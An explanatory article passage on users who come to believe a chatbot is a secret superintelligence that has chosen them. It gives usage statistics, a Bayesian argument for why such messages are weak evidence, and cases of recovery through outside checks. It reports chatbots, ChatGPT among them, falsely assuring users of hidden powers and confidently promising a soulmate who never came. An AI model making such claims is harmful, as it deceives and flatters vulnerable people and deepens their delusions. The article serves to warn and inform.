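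Nobody has counted how many people believe an AI has chosen them, and the available figures measure other things. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. Many of them may have had other delusions or become ill for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. Anthropic found that about one in 1,300 Claude conversations had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, but this includes conspiracy theories, and a conversation can have that potential without deluding anyone. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* reports that the founder of the Human Line Project, a support group, has heard from more than 400 people with stories of AI-induced delusions.

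These figures may also be out of date. Most of the chats that Moore and colleagues studied were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in 2026. The company says an October 2025 update reduced unsuitable replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%.

### What such a message is worth as evidence

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that it is secretly a superintelligence and has chosen her. To judge whether this is true, she has to consider how often ordinary chatbots send the same message. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in a billion is really in contact with a hidden superintelligence, which always sends this message, and that ordinary chatbots send it to one user in 10,000. Among a billion users, one then receives a genuine message and about 100,000 receive a false one. The odds that hers is genuine are about 1 to 100,000.

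Bayes' rule gives the same answer. It multiplies the odds before the message by how many times more likely the message is if the contact is real than if it isn't: 10⁻⁹ × (1 ÷ 10⁻⁴) = 10⁻⁵. OpenAI makes a similar point about rare conditions. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

If she thought real contact was a thousand times more likely to begin with, the odds would still be only 1 to 100. One in a billion may even be too high, because a hidden superintelligence would have to exist, and the public evidence from 2026 shows several companies in a close race. The message also doesn't fit any of the reasons for contact very well. An AI that wanted something would ask for it, one that cared equally about everyone would have told her neighbours too, and a secretive one would not announce itself. If a real superintelligence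 would send such a message only one time in ten, the odds based on the one-in-a-billion estimate fall to 1 to a million.

Asking a chatbot whether it is sure adds almost no evidence that a superintelligence is speaking, because its answer continues from what it has already written. Micky Small, a screenwriter in Los Angeles, asked ChatGPT whether the soulmate it had promised her was coming to the beach. It said it was absolutely sure, but nobody came. CBS News notes that around that time ChatGPT became able to draw on all of a user's past conversations, so a chatbot can know private details about someone without any hidden powers. Even a correct new theorem would be weak evidence, because AI companies' models now prove many new theorems.

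A check from outside the conversation is much more informative. Brooks began to doubt when none of the authorities replied, and he stopped believing after Google's chatbot Gemini told him that ChatGPT's claims were impossible. James was still trying to rescue his chatbot when he read about Brooks in The New York Times. He had thought the mission was a secret between him and the bot, but he learned that Brooks, a stranger in Toronto, had been having much the same conversation.
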